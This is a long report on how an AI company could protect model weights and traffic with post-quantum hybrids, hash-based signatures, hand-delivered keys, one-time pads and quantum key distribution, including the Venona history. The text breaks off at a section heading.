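The case for unstructured lattices has also weakened slightly. In September, *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n + o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) proved that an ordinary computer can solve certain versions of unstructured LWE in time whose exponent is proportional to n/ln ln n. The divisor ln ln n grows only from about 1.8 when n is 512 to 2.6 when n is a million. The proof covers limited combinations of error size and wrap-around number and does not directly apply to ML-KEM. CIRG's preference for unstructured lattices still seems reasonable, but they are not immune to new algorithms.

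### Combining two schemes

A hybrid key exchange avoids relying on lattices alone. Two computers opening a connection run two key exchanges, typically Curve25519 and the lattice-based ML-KEM, and get a secret from each. They hash both secrets together to produce the session key, the temporary symmetric key that encrypts the connection. An attacker who has broken only ML-KEM knows one input but can't calculate the session key without the other. The session key stays secret if either exchange remains unbroken, as long as the hash function is secure.

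Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM now protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare's network, usually combined with an older method. Ryan adds that Signal and iMessage also use it.

A hybrid fails when an attacker can break both halves. A large quantum computer would break Curve25519, so against an attacker who has one, the hybrid is only as strong as ML-KEM. An attacker can record a connection today and decrypt it once both halves are broken, even if the breaks come years apart. If, for illustration, each half had a 10% chance of failing within 20 years and the failures were independent, the chance of losing both would be 1%. Independence is doubtful, however, now that the same AI systems can attack both problems.

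A better long-term hybrid would combine two schemes that both resist quantum computers but rest on different mathematics. NIST has chosen HQC, a key-exchange scheme based on error-correcting codes, as its backup to ML-KEM, but *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reported in December that the standard was still unfinished. In the meantime, ML-KEM could be paired with an unstructured lattice scheme, although progress in attacking lattices in general might affect both.

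Some attackers can read the data without breaking a hybrid key exchange. Someone who can forge signatures in real time can pose as each computer to the other, take part in both key exchanges and read everything the computers send. An attacker who interferes with the opening messages may also cause the software to fall back to an older, single exchange, unless both sides refuse anything weaker than the hybrid. A hybrid also can't protect a session key that malware has copied from one of the computers.

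Government policy has been slow to accommodate hybrids. When NIST published a draft timetable for retiring elliptic curves, Bernstein (2024), in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, asked it to state that hybrids containing them would still be allowed. Banning these hybrids would remove a second layer of protection just as people began to depend on lattices. The final version, from October 2026, confirms that products with hybrid key exchange can pass the government's cryptographic testing (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*).

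### Replacing an algorithm that fails

Crypto-agility is the ability to replace one cryptographic algorithm with another without interrupting operations or weakening security. NIST's (2025) definition covers hardware and infrastructure as well as software. A company with this ability could switch from ML-KEM to HQC, for example, by changing a setting on its servers instead of redesigning them.

Agility shortens the time during which new messages are exposed after a break. It works well for signatures, because a computer that has stopped accepting the old algorithm will reject any later forgery. But changing the encryption algorithm can't protect data an attacker has already copied, such as a recorded transfer of a weight file. A company therefore needs hybrids as well as agility.

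The main obstacle is equipment that can't accept updates. The NSA warned on 2 December that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). For example, if a security chip checks signatures with an algorithm fixed at the factory and that algorithm fails, the chip has to be replaced.

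### Signatures from hash functions alone

Hash-based signatures don't rely on lattice problems or factoring being hard. In the simplest version, which Leslie Lamport devised in the 1970s, a signer signs a single bit by first picking two random secrets, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishing the hash of each. To sign a 1, the signer reveals the secret for 1. Anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash. To forge a signature for 0 instead, an attacker would have to find an input that produces the other published hash.

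To sign a file, the signer repeats this for each of the 256 bits in the file's fingerprint, which takes 512 secrets. With 32-byte hashes, the public key is about 16 kilobytes and the signature 8 kilobytes. The key is safe to use only once, because a second signature would reveal more of the secrets and let a forger combine secrets from both signatures to make a new one. Practical schemes use a tree of hashes to combine a huge number of such keys into one short public key.

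NIST (2024) published a hash-based signature standard, SLH-DSA, alongside ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its signatures are 8 to 50 kilobytes, compared with 2.4 kilobytes for ML-DSA-44 and 64 bytes for P-256. That size is a burden for a website that opens thousands of connections a second, but trivial for a software update or a terabyte of weights. SLH-DSA relies only on assumptions about hash functions. Other signature schemes also hash a file before signing it, so they need the same kind of assumption plus another one.

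The secrets must be unpredictable, because anyone can test a guess by hashing it. Before Anthropic's lattice papers came out, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the main paper's title so he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson describes how Michael DeBono used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. This required no flaw in the hash function, because a paper's title is far easier to guess than 256 random bits.

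### Keys delivered by hand

Hash functions can't replace public-key encryption, but two sites that can exchange a key in person don't need it. A trusted courier carries a random 256-bit key from one site to the other, and both use it with AES-256, a symmetric cipher. Security then depends on the courier and the strength of AES-256, so an advance against RSA, elliptic curves or lattices would not affect it.

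AES-256's longer key provides a margin of safety against quantum computers. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, could find a 256-bit key in roughly 2^128 steps instead of 2^256. A 128-bit key would take about 2^64 steps, although these are hard to divide among many machines. AES-256 also has 14 rounds, while Claude's impractical attack on AES-128 reached seven.

The drawback is that a courier has to deliver the keys. If every pair of sites needs its own key, ten sites need 45 keys and a thousand need 499,500. That is manageable for a company linking its own data centres, but not for a public service whose customers are strangers. A key that stays in use for years also puts years of recorded traffic at risk if someone steals it. To limit this, both ends can regularly hash the current key to make the next one, then erase the old one. A thief who steals a key then can't read earlier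 traffic, but can read later traffic until a courier delivers a new key.

Two data centres can also combine the two approaches by feeding a hand-delivered key into the same hash function as the secrets from a hybrid exchange. An eavesdropper then has to obtain the hand-delivered key as well as break Curve25519 and ML-KEM. For links that carry weights, this precaution takes little effort and guards against an unexpected break in public-key cryptography. The security is still computational, because a 256-bit key protects far more than 256 bits of data.

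### Migration dates

President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 on 22 June 2026. It covers federal agencies' most valuable and sensitive systems and, according to DigiCert (2026), sets separate deadlines for key agreement and signatures. The previous government-wide target was 2035, according to The Hacker News (2026), and national security systems follow a separate schedule. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the order also affects government contractors, which include several AI companies.

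The NSA requires quantum-resistant algorithms in new purchases for national security systems from the start of 2027. The agency issued its December warning 30 days before that date, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

| Who | What has to change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems, with critical ones earlier | First half of 2027 |
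| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | Key agreement in the most important systems | 31 December 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Signatures in the same systems | 31 December 2031 |

NIST's timetable is already out of date. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), published on 27 October, deprecated RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, meaning that people may still use them but accept a risk in doing so. The draft had applied that date only to the weakest approved keys, such as RSA-2048. Five weeks after publishing the final version, NIST said it would bring the retirement dates forward again but gave no new ones. It told organisations to start with their high-risk and critical systems.

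Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own migration to take several more years, but they have since moved the target to the first half of 2027. Hardware will probably be the hardest part, since many security chips can hold only RSA-2048 or P-256 keys.

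## Which safeguards would fail if a given assumption fell?

An AI company uses the same few algorithms in many places. AES encrypts both the weights on disk and the traffic between buildings, and a single elliptic curve may secure staff logins, software updates and internal server certificates. One mathematical advance could therefore weaken several safeguards at once and leave others untouched.

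Companies try to keep their most important keys in dedicated hardware. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and signs on request without releasing its keys. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a smaller chip that does a similar job for one laptop or server. Korchagin's *TPMs and the Linux Kernel* describes the TPM as passive because it only answers commands. According to *Jonathan McDowell*, an All Systems Go! conference page about a Meta engineer, Meta has worked on keeping the most privileged private keys of its server fleet in TPMs.

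Secure boot stops a computer from loading any program in its start-up sequence that lacks a trusted signature, as Garrett explains in *Secure Hibernation in a Lockdown World*. Attestation lets a second computer check what the first is running before sending it anything secret. Hashes can document a training run. A developer publishes the hash of a training log or a saved copy of the weights, and an inspector who later receives the file can check that its hash matches.

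| Safeguard | What it depends on | What an attacker gains if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage of weights | AES | A working model from a stolen drive or backup |
| Hardware modules that hold keys | Tamper resistance and, for private keys, RSA or elliptic curves | The private keys, without touching the module |
| Traffic between data centres | Curve25519, often with ML-KEM, to agree on a key; signatures to identify each end; AES for the data | Everything recorded so far, or control of the link from now on |
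| Staff logins | Mostly P-256 signatures | The ability to log in as an employee |
| Signed software and firmware | RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, and a hash function | Installation of the attacker's program as a genuine update |
| Secure boot | The same, often with a key fixed at the factory | Control of a machine from the moment it starts |
| Attestation | The chip maker's signature, and a hash function | A false report that persuades the company to send weights or keys to an unsafe machine |
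| Hash-based records of training runs | A hash function | A false record with the same fingerprint as the true one |

Encrypted storage depends on AES alone only if the company also protects the AES key with symmetric encryption. Companies usually encrypt a large file with one key, then encrypt that key with a master key. If the master key is an RSA key, a thief who has copied the encrypted weights and their encrypted key could decrypt the weights by breaking RSA, without attacking AES.

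A hardware security module (HSM) stops an intruder from copying a private key, but it would not protect the key if an attacker had an algorithm fast enough to calculate it from the public key. Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, points out that public keys are easy to obtain. People publish some on purpose, and others end up in backups and logs.

### 256-bit elliptic curves weaken

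This has probably happened already, at least for P-256. Stored weights and hash-based records would be unaffected, because neither uses a curve. Links without ML-KEM would be exposed, as would logins, certificates and updates that depend on 256-bit curves.

Browser makers expect governments, rather than ordinary criminals, to use the attack. Mozilla's cryptographers Dennis Jackson and John Schanck, quoted in *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), say nobody has told them what the discovery is. They understand it to be a substantial advance that runs on ordinary computers, and think well-funded states could use it to pose an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets. Lefkowitz (2026), in *Don't Panic!*, says that anyone who has to ask whether to worry does not need to. That is reasonable advice for the general public, but a company with frontier weights is the kind of target a state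 would pay to attack.

Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, similarly infers that the attack takes substantial resources, because Chrome's new rule covers the keys of certificate authorities but not those of individual websites. If the attack took few resources, Hurst would have expected Google to block the curve everywhere. Keys that sign for more and last longer are more valuable targets, so an AI company should worry first about its firmware-signing keys and the root key of its internal certificates, and only later about one employee's login.

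The web can change quickly because browser makers can set a deadline, most certificates expire within 90 days, and every browser already accepts P-384 and RSA. About a quarter of current web certificates come from authorities with P-256 keys, but more than 99% of those certificates will expire before Chrome's deadline of 15 March 2027.

An AI company's internal servers have no such deadline. They often identify one another with certificates from the company's own private authority, which Chrome's rule exempts (Hurst, 2026, *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*). The company controls both ends of these connections, so it can replace the certificates as fast as its hardware allows, but it has to decide to do so.

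Staff logins are harder to move to a larger curve. Many organisations give employees a YubiKey, a small device that proves who they are with a signature. Petersson reports that every device in the YubiKey 5 series supports P-256, but only those with firmware 5.6 or later support P-384 for logins. The firmware can't be updated after manufacture. The login service must also accept P-384, so an employee with a newer device can't switch to it alone. A company that runs its own login service can require P-384 if it replaces the older devices.

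### All pre-quantum public-key methods fall

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break RSA and every elliptic curve, including P-384. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, traces the threat to an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Further advances in attacks using ordinary computers might also break RSA and these curves.

Much the same safeguards would be exposed as when only the smaller curves weaken, but the easy repairs would no longer work. If only the smaller curves weaken, companies can replace P-256 with P-384 or RSA-3072, which most software already supports. If those fail too, every login, certificate and update needs a post-quantum signature, and much of today's hardware can't produce or check one. Petersson notes that Yubico's planned post-quantum key needs a new chip, so customers will have to buy new devices.

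Secure boot will take longer still. Microsoft plans to offer a post-quantum version as an option in Windows 11 27H2 and make it the default in 2028, according to Linington's *Microsoft documents Windows 11 27H2 with PQC UEFI Secure Boot*. The post-quantum version requires recent firmware with 256 kilobytes of storage for settings and keys, which some existing computers may not have. Its signature format combines an ML-DSA signature with a P-384 signature in case either fails.

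Government plans allow for some systems migrating late. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) tells agencies to remove as much quantum risk "as feasible" by the end of 2030.

### Lattices fall too

An attacker who could also solve lattice problems would break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, so the usual hybrid of Curve25519 and ML-KEM would fail.

Signatures would survive this better than public-key encryption. A company could sign its software, firmware and certificates with the hash-based SLH-DSA, but it would have no NIST standard for key agreement until HQC is finished. It could still protect links between data centres with hand-delivered keys, but not connections with customers. The result would resemble Minicrypt, a hypothetical world that has signatures but no public-key encryption.

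### AES or a standard hash function weakens

A serious weakness in AES would be the worst of these cases for secrecy, since AES encrypts both the stored weights and the traffic on nearly every link. Post-quantum migration would not help, because links that use ML-KEM to establish keys still encrypt the data with AES. The company could re-encrypt its files with another cipher, but any copies already stolen would still be protected only by AES.

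A new attack on AES-256 would have to take far more than 20 bits off its security to make the weights readable. An attack that took off 20 bits would be about a million times faster than trying every key but would still need 2^236 operations.

If a hash function is broken, the damage depends on which attack becomes practical. Finding any two files with the same fingerprint is much easier than finding a file that matches a fingerprint someone else has published. With MD5, an obsolete hash function, a laptop can find two matching files in seconds, but nobody knows a practical way to find a file that matches a given fingerprint.

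Records of training runs would fail early if someone found a way to create two files with the same fingerprint. A developer who wanted to mislead an inspector could prepare a true record and a false one with the same fingerprint, and later show whichever suited. An outsider who wanted to replace an existing software update would have to match the fingerprint of a file they hadn't created, which is harder, unless they could first get the company to sign a file they had made. A method that only found matching pairs would not expose an encrypted link either, because it would not reveal the session key.

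### A weights file recorded in 2026

Suppose that in December 2026 a company sends a two-terabyte weights file from one data centre to another, and a spy taps the cable and copies the encrypted traffic. The spy can't read the copy now, but can store it in case the encryption is later broken. This is usually called "harvest now, decrypt later" (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026, citing NIST). The NSA says adversaries are already doing it, in a press release quoted by Tsai.

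If the file travels over a single connection, one successful attack on the key exchange lets the spy decrypt the whole file. The table shows whether the spy could read the file on three kinds of link, all of which encrypt the data with AES-256.

| What has failed | Curve25519 only | Curve25519 and ML-KEM | Both, plus a hand-delivered key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic curves | Yes, at a price | No | No |
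| All pre-quantum public-key methods | Yes | No | No |
| Lattices as well | Yes | Yes | No |
| AES-256, severely | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On the first kind of link, the spy might be able to read the weights within months, while the model is still close to the best in the world, if the new attack extends to Curve25519 and a rich state can afford it. Valsorda warns that older connections may be decryptable much sooner than anyone had planned. If the attack is too expensive or works only on P-256, the spy has to wait for a better one or for a large quantum computer. Nobody knows when either will arrive, but governments are preparing for the early 2030s.

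With ML-KEM added, the spy must wait for a better attack on lattices, and the best one so far would still need more than 2^1000 quantum operations. No forecast of a practical lattice attack or a severe break in AES-256 has any real basis. As long as the hand-delivered key stays secret, a severe break in AES-256 is the only one of these failures that would expose the link that uses that key.

The stolen weights lose value while the spy waits for a quantum computer that can decrypt them. Suppose the model cost $1 billion to train. If better methods kept halving the computation needed about every eight months, as they did until 2023, a rival could train an equally capable model for about $125 million at the end of 2028, $16 million at the end of 2030 and $240,000 at the end of 2034. Cheaper chips would lower those figures further. By the time the spy could decrypt the weights, most states that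 wanted such a model would probably have a better one.

An attacker might still use an old weights file to work out how to get round the safeguards of later models built from it, or to extract any private text that the model had memorised. But the spy's recordings of other traffic could be worth more by then, because a customer's medical or legal questions from 2026 will still be private in 2040, when the weights from that time will have little use. So an AI company has two reasons to add ML-KEM to its links: to protect weights against an attack that may already exist, and to protect user data against one that may take decades to develop.

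### Why signatures are easier to repair

Replacing a broken algorithm can't protect traffic that a spy has already recorded because, as Hurst notes, the spy will still have a copy. But a forged signature is useful only while some computer accepts it, so most migration plans put key exchange before signatures.

The private discoveries have weakened the case for that order. Defenders could expect some warning of a large quantum computer, because it would take years to build. They would get no warning of a secret method that runs on ordinary computers, and its owner could start forging signatures at once. Valsorda now treats post-quantum signatures as urgent too.

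When a company replaces a signing key, it also has to find and remove the old one everywhere. Hurst explains that if an attacker can forge certificates under an old root key, any computer that still trusts the old root, such as a forgotten server, is exposed even if it already trusts the replacement.

Once forgery becomes possible, a signature on an archived 2026 training record no longer proves who signed it, because someone could have forged it later. The company can keep the signature useful as evidence by having an independent party record a dated hash of the signed file before the signature scheme fails.

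### Keys fixed in hardware

A chip maker can store a key by burning microscopic fuses, which nobody can restore, or by building it into permanent memory. This stops an attacker from substituting another key, but it also stops the owner from replacing the key.

The consequences depend on the type of key. Vaillant's *HSM done right* describes a chip that needs only 256 fuses for its secret and can hide them from software until the next restart. Such a secret can be the key for a symmetric method that does not depend on RSA, elliptic curves or lattices. But if a chip checks its boot software with a fixed public key and the signature algorithm fails, an attacker can sign software that the chip will accept for the rest of its working life.

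Hurst suggests that buyers ask a vendor how to change the algorithm that checks a device's firmware. If the change requires replacing the board, it is better to know before signing the contract. YubiKey owners faced this problem in 2024, when researchers found a flaw in the Infineon chip inside older devices. Petersson recalls that the only hardware fix was a new device.

Garrett argues that a weakened key in hardware may still be better than a strong key on disk. Most older TPMs can't hold a P-384 key, and signing with RSA-2048 is much slower than with P-256, which is a problem if the chip has to sign every request between servers. An owner who wants P-384 would have to keep the key in an ordinary file, where an intruder could copy it. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from a TPM costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, the new attack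 doesn't give a thief a cheaper way to get the key, and moving the key to disk would only make it easier to steal.

The argument is sound within its limits, but it depends on how many operations it takes to break P-256, and that number is unpublished. Petersson mentions one outside guess of between 2^64 and 2^85 operations and stresses that it is speculation. The upper figure is about two million times the lower one, so the range is too wide to settle the question.

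Garrett's comparison also leaves out distance. Extracting a key from a chip generally requires getting hold of the chip, whereas an attacker on another continent can start from the public key. A state might pay $1 million for the remote attack rather than $30,000 for one that needs a person inside the data centre. Keeping the weak key in hardware could still be better than storing a key in a file, because a remote intruder can copy the file for far less than either sum. Keeping P-256 in old TPMs is a reasonable temporary measure for ordinary servers. A company that trains frontier models can afford new hardware for the few keys that could unlock the weights or approve new firmware.

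### Would a thief attack the mathematics at all?

Most thieves would not need to break the cryptography. The known leaks of weights involved people with legitimate access, and attackers have recently found other ways to get what a cryptographic break would give them.

| Goal | Cryptographic route | Route that needed no cryptanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Read an encrypted disk | Break AES | Guess the PIN |
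| Start unapproved software | Forge a boot signature | Use an old program with a valid signature |
| Impersonate websites | Calculate a certificate authority's private key | Obtain a copy of the key |

The disk attack exploits flaws in the hardware that limits guesses and doesn't break AES. A TPM can tie a disk's encryption key to one machine, so a thief who steals only the drive can't open it even with the owner's passphrase, as mjg59 explains in *A short introduction to TPMs*. But Ferreira (2026), in *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs*, reports flaws that cut the longest time needed to find a six-digit PIN from 19 years to 20 days. That allows a guess every two seconds instead of every ten minutes. Some affected machines need new hardware.

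Secure Boot failed in a similarly ordinary way. TechSpot's *Microsoft finally patched Secure Boot bypasses that were hiding in plain sight* describes 11 old start-up programs that let attackers bypass it. The programs had genuine signatures, and computers still accepted them. According to a page accompanying Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), a researcher reported that the private keys of eight certificate authorities under the Indian company eMudhra had been compromised.

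Valsorda ranks the move to post-quantum methods above all other work in cryptography, but says that remote code execution flaws may matter more. For a company at about RAND's security level 3, those flaws almost certainly matter more.

Attackers sometimes break cryptography instead of relying on software flaws or insiders. Flame, espionage software that researchers discovered in 2012, spread by posing as a Microsoft update. Its makers had forged a Microsoft certificate using an MD5 collision, in which two different inputs have the same fingerprint, and their technique was new to academic cryptographers. They could also find software flaws, but the forged certificate let them disguise Flame as an update that Windows computers were designed to accept.

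Cryptanalysis also has advantages over the other routes. A spy who records a cable outside the building leaves no trace in the company's logs and needs no insider. An employee may report a bribe and a company may patch a software flaw, but a mathematical weakness takes a long time to remove.

These advantages matter more when the company's other defences are strong. A state would have no need to attack elliptic-curve cryptography if a stolen password would do. As the company vets its staff, isolates its network and removes exploitable software, the easier attacks stop working and cryptographic ones become relatively attractive. Under the SL5 draft, for example, large transfers leave the guarded network only on encrypted drives, so someone who stole a drive in transit would have to break the encryption or obtain the key.

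## Can model weights be encrypted with a one-time pad?

Model weights can be encrypted with a one-time pad while they are in storage or in transit. A thief who stole a drive of weights encrypted this way could not read them with any amount of computing power, even if AES were completely broken. The drawback is Shannon's requirement that the key be as long as the message.

A model with one trillion parameters (weights), stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. The pad is therefore one terabyte as well. Each transfer needs a fresh pad, so a company that sends an updated model to another data centre every week would use 52 terabytes of pad a year.

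Making that much randomness is easy with the right hardware. The device in *33 Gbit/s source-device-independent quantum random number generator based on heterodyne detection* (2025) measures tiny random fluctuations in light and turns them into 33.92 billion random bits a second, enough for a terabyte in about four minutes. The chip-sized generator in *100 Gbps Integrated Quantum Random Number Generator Based on Vacuum Fluctuations* (2022) would need 80 seconds. Saving the pad takes longer, because each end needs a copy and a drive that writes a gigabyte a second needs 17 minutes per copy.

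Delivering the pads is manageable too. A courier can carry 40 pads on ten four-terabyte drives, enough for nine months of weekly transfers. If the trip takes a day, the courier delivers an average of 3.7 billion bits of key per second.

### Guarding the pad

A courier who can carry a terabyte of pad could carry the weights instead, but the company can deliver the pad months before the model exists. If a drive goes missing on the way, the company discards that pad and sends another. The thief learns nothing about the weights, because the company never encrypts anything with the stolen pad.

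Once the company has used the pad, anyone who recorded the encrypted file can decrypt the weights if they get any copy of the pad, even years later. A courier who lets someone copy the drive and then delivers it as usual is therefore more dangerous than one who loses it, because the company will go on to use the copied pad. The company has to guard the pad as closely as the weights, from the moment the generator produces it until both ends have destroyed their copies.

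An AES key is much easier to guard than a pad because it is at most 32 bytes long and fits inside a hardware security module. A terabyte pad would have to be stored on ordinary drives, where an insider could copy it. For a company at about RAND's security level 3, whose main weaknesses are insiders and software flaws, replacing AES with a pad would probably make theft easier.

A pad is more useful when the company can keep it away from the encrypted file. For example, the company could store a backup of the weights with the encrypted file in one city and the pad in another. A thief would need both to recover the weights, so a corrupt guard with access to only one site couldn't leak them. No later advance in mathematics or computing would change that. This is also the simplest way of splitting a secret by XOR. The backup takes twice the space, and losing either the file or the pad makes it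 unrecoverable.

Like AES, a pad can't protect weights in use, because the chip has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. Each machine that serves customers would need both the pad and the encrypted file, which defeats the purpose of keeping them apart.

### Reuse and the Venona messages

Using a pad twice removes its protection because XORing the two ciphertexts cancels the key. Writing ⊕ for XOR, with messages M₁ and M₂ and pad K,

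(M₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (M₂ ⊕ K) = M₁ ⊕ M₂.

With the pad 0110, for example, the messages 1011 and 0011 become 1101 and 0101. XORing these ciphertexts gives 1000, so an eavesdropper without the pad can tell that the messages differ only in their first bit. If a company sent a model and then a retrained version under the same pad, the eavesdropper would learn exactly which bits had changed. If one of the two files were public, such as an openly released model, the eavesdropper could XOR it with its ciphertext to get the pad, then decrypt the other file.

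The Venona project, in which American codebreakers read Soviet messages, shows how much work an attacker will put into breaking a reused pad. A Soviet clerk replaced each word or phrase with a four-digit number from a codebook, then added random digits from a page of the pad. Moscow sent the pads to its missions abroad in sealed packets.

The main problem was how the pads were printed, not the couriers and clerks. According to Benson and Warner's *Venona* (1996), a joint NSA and CIA history, the KGB's cryptographic centre printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages over a few months in early 1942. It bound them into different pads, often under different page numbers. Nobody knows why, although the Soviet state was under great strain at the time. As a result, a trade official reporting on American supplies could use the same random digits as a KGB officer in New York.

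Lieutenant Richard Hallock found the duplicate pages in the trade messages in the autumn of 1943. Some thought that two uses of a page were too few to exploit. In November 1944, his colleagues found a way to match pages in the trade messages with pages in a second system, which turned out to be the KGB's. The KGB had made this easier that May by changing how its messages marked their starting point.

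Cancelling the pad left the analysts with codebook numbers, whose meanings they still had to work out. Meredith Gardner began reading parts of KGB messages in the summer of 1946, about two years after the KGB sent them.

How much the analysts could read depended on how many duplicate pages the KGB had used. The NSA's *Venona Story* reports that 1.8% of messages from the KGB's New York office to Moscow were readable for 1942, 15% for 1943 and 49% for 1944. Passages encrypted with unduplicated pages stayed unreadable after 37 years of work by the same analysts, which is some of the best historical evidence that the one-time pad is secure in practice.

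Moscow probably learned of the flaw from its agents William Weisband and Kim Philby. By the late 1940s, when the consequences became clear, it had already used most of the duplicate pages and couldn't take back the telegrams the Americans had copied.

A modern system could erase each stretch of pad immediately after use. That would stop a careless operator from reusing the pad, but it would not have stopped a factory from printing the same page twice. It might also fail if someone restored a server from a backup and the server reused part of the pad.

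### Pads stretched from a short seed

Instead of carrying terabytes of key, a company could deliver a random 256-bit seed and have a program at each end stretch it to a terabyte. This is ordinary short-key encryption, even though the stretched key would look like a pad. Its security is only computational, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every seed until one produced a working model.

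Physical generators condense their raw measurements to remove the predictable part. The 33 Gbit/s device records about 77 billion bits a second and reduces them to 34 billion. Its output passes the standard statistical tests for randomness, but so would the output of a good pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed. A buyer therefore can't tell from the output alone whether a box contains a physical source or a short seed that its maker has kept, so somebody has to inspect the hardware.

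### Detecting changes

An attacker who flips a bit of a one-time-pad ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted message. In most number formats, one bit of each weight determines its sign, so the attacker could reverse the sign of chosen weights without reading any of them.

Wegman and Carter showed how to detect such changes in *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality* (1981). Their method works even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short tag from the file. The receiver, who has the same key, recalculates the tag and rejects the file if the two tags don't match.

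In one common version, the key consists of two random 128-bit numbers, r and s. For a file m of a single 128-bit block, the tag is

tag = m·r + s,

calculated in a finite number system with 2^128 elements. This is the equation of a straight line with a secret slope and a secret starting height. An attacker who intercepts the file and its tag knows one point on the line. To forge a tag for a different file, the attacker has to name a second point, but a line of any slope can pass through the first. A faster computer doesn't help, because nothing the attacker has seen favours one slope over another. The sender must not use the same r and s for a second file, because two points would reveal the line.

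For a file of L blocks, the line becomes a curve:

tag = m₁·r^L + m₂·r^(L−1) + … + m_L·r + s.

The attacker now has to guess how much the tag changes when the file changes. That change is a polynomial in r of degree at most L, which can equal any given value for at most L choices of r, so the chance of a successful forgery is at most L/2^128. A terabyte contains 62.5 billion blocks, or about 2^36, so the chance is at most about 2^-92, or one in 5 × 10^27.

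This protection needs only 32 bytes of key per file, compared with a terabyte for secrecy. Shannon's bound applies to secrecy, and a tag can be short because the receiver tolerates a tiny chance of accepting a forged file. A one-terabyte drive could hold keys for about 31 billion transfers, so a company that already delivers keys by hand could add this protection at almost no cost. LibreTexts' *Carter Wegman MACs* describes the everyday version, in which a block cipher such as AES does part of the calculation, so the guarantee is only computational. Neither version replaces a digital signature, because the receiver has the same key as the sender and could have made the tag.

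### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution (QKD) creates a shared key by sending very faint pulses of light, usually through optical fibre. In the most common protocol, BB84, the sender encodes a random bit in each pulse in one of two ways, chosen at random. The receiver measures each pulse in one of two ways, also chosen at random. The sender and receiver then compare their choices over an ordinary line and keep only the bits for which the choices matched.

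An eavesdropper has to measure the pulses without knowing how the sender encoded them, and this disturbs some of them. The two sides compare a sample of their bits and discard the key if they find too many errors. Otherwise they correct the remaining errors and shorten the key enough to remove anything an eavesdropper could have learned. Shannon's bound does not apply because it assumes the attacker has a copy of everything sent, and nobody can copy unknown quantum states perfectly.

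QKD's key rate falls steeply with distance. The table shows how long it would take to generate a one-terabyte pad at the rates in three papers. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) used hollow-core fibre in *High-rate continuous-variable quantum key distribution coexisting with Tb/s coherent classical transmission*. *High-rate quantum key distribution exceeding 110 Mb/s* (2023) covers 10 km of standard fibre, and *5-GHz chip-based quantum key distribution with 1Mbps secure key rate* (2025) covers the longer distances.

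| Link | Key per second | Time for a one-terabyte pad |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km, standard fibre | 115.8 million bits | 19 hours |
| 24.3 km, hollow-core fibre | 150 million bits | 15 hours |
| 150 km, standard fibre | 1.08 million bits | 86 days |
| 200 km, standard fibre | 105,000 bits | 2.4 years |

The researchers projected the hollow-core figure from signals they recorded and processed afterwards. Sharing a fibre with ordinary internet traffic can reduce the rate much further. *Benchmarking Quantum Key Distribution Hardware Across Operating Conditions* (Horgan, Dey and colleagues, 2026) compares ten such experiments, with rates from 1.7 million bits a second down to 73. At 73 bits a second, generating the pad would take nearly 3,500 years.

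Two buildings in the same city could therefore generate a pad for a weekly transfer, but two sites 150 km apart could not. On any trip that takes a day, the courier with ten drives delivers key about 25 times as fast as the hollow-core link.

Most users of quantum key distribution (QKD) don't attempt one-time pads. Technopolis, a consultancy, interviewed 38 specialists for the British government's *Quantum key distribution research report* (2026) and found QKD only in research, test networks and pilots, which typically encrypted data with AES. An attacker with unlimited computing power can read AES-encrypted data however the two sides obtained their key. The French, German, Dutch and Swedish security agencies' *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution* makes this objection and concludes that QKD suits only niche uses.

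QKD also doesn't verify the identity of either side, so an attacker could pose as each to the other, as in any unauthenticated key exchange. To prevent this, the two sides have to authenticate their messages on the ordinary line. If they already share a short secret, they can use Wegman and Carter's method and set aside some of each new key to authenticate the next exchange. So QKD can turn a small shared secret into a large one, but somebody has to deliver the first secret another way. The two sides could use post-quantum signatures instead, but then security would again depend on a hardness assumption. That assumption has to hold only during the exchange, because forging a signature later would not reveal the key.

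Distance is another problem, because commercial systems reach about 100 km and longer routes need relay stations, known as trusted nodes, that know the key. A 1,000 km link would need about nine of them, and an insider at any one could copy the pad. The NSA's *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* page lists this insider risk among five reasons for not supporting QKD in national security systems. Two others are that researchers have successfully attacked commercial QKD equipment and that anyone who disturbs the light can stop the link from producing keys. Britain's NCSC doesn't support QKD for government or military use either.

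European governments are still investing in QKD, and all 27 EU member states have signed up to a plan for a shared quantum network. Many of the people Technopolis interviewed attributed the problems to the technology's immaturity, and better hardware may solve some of them. For weights, though, a courier already delivers keys faster than QKD and needs no relay stations.

### The bounded-storage model

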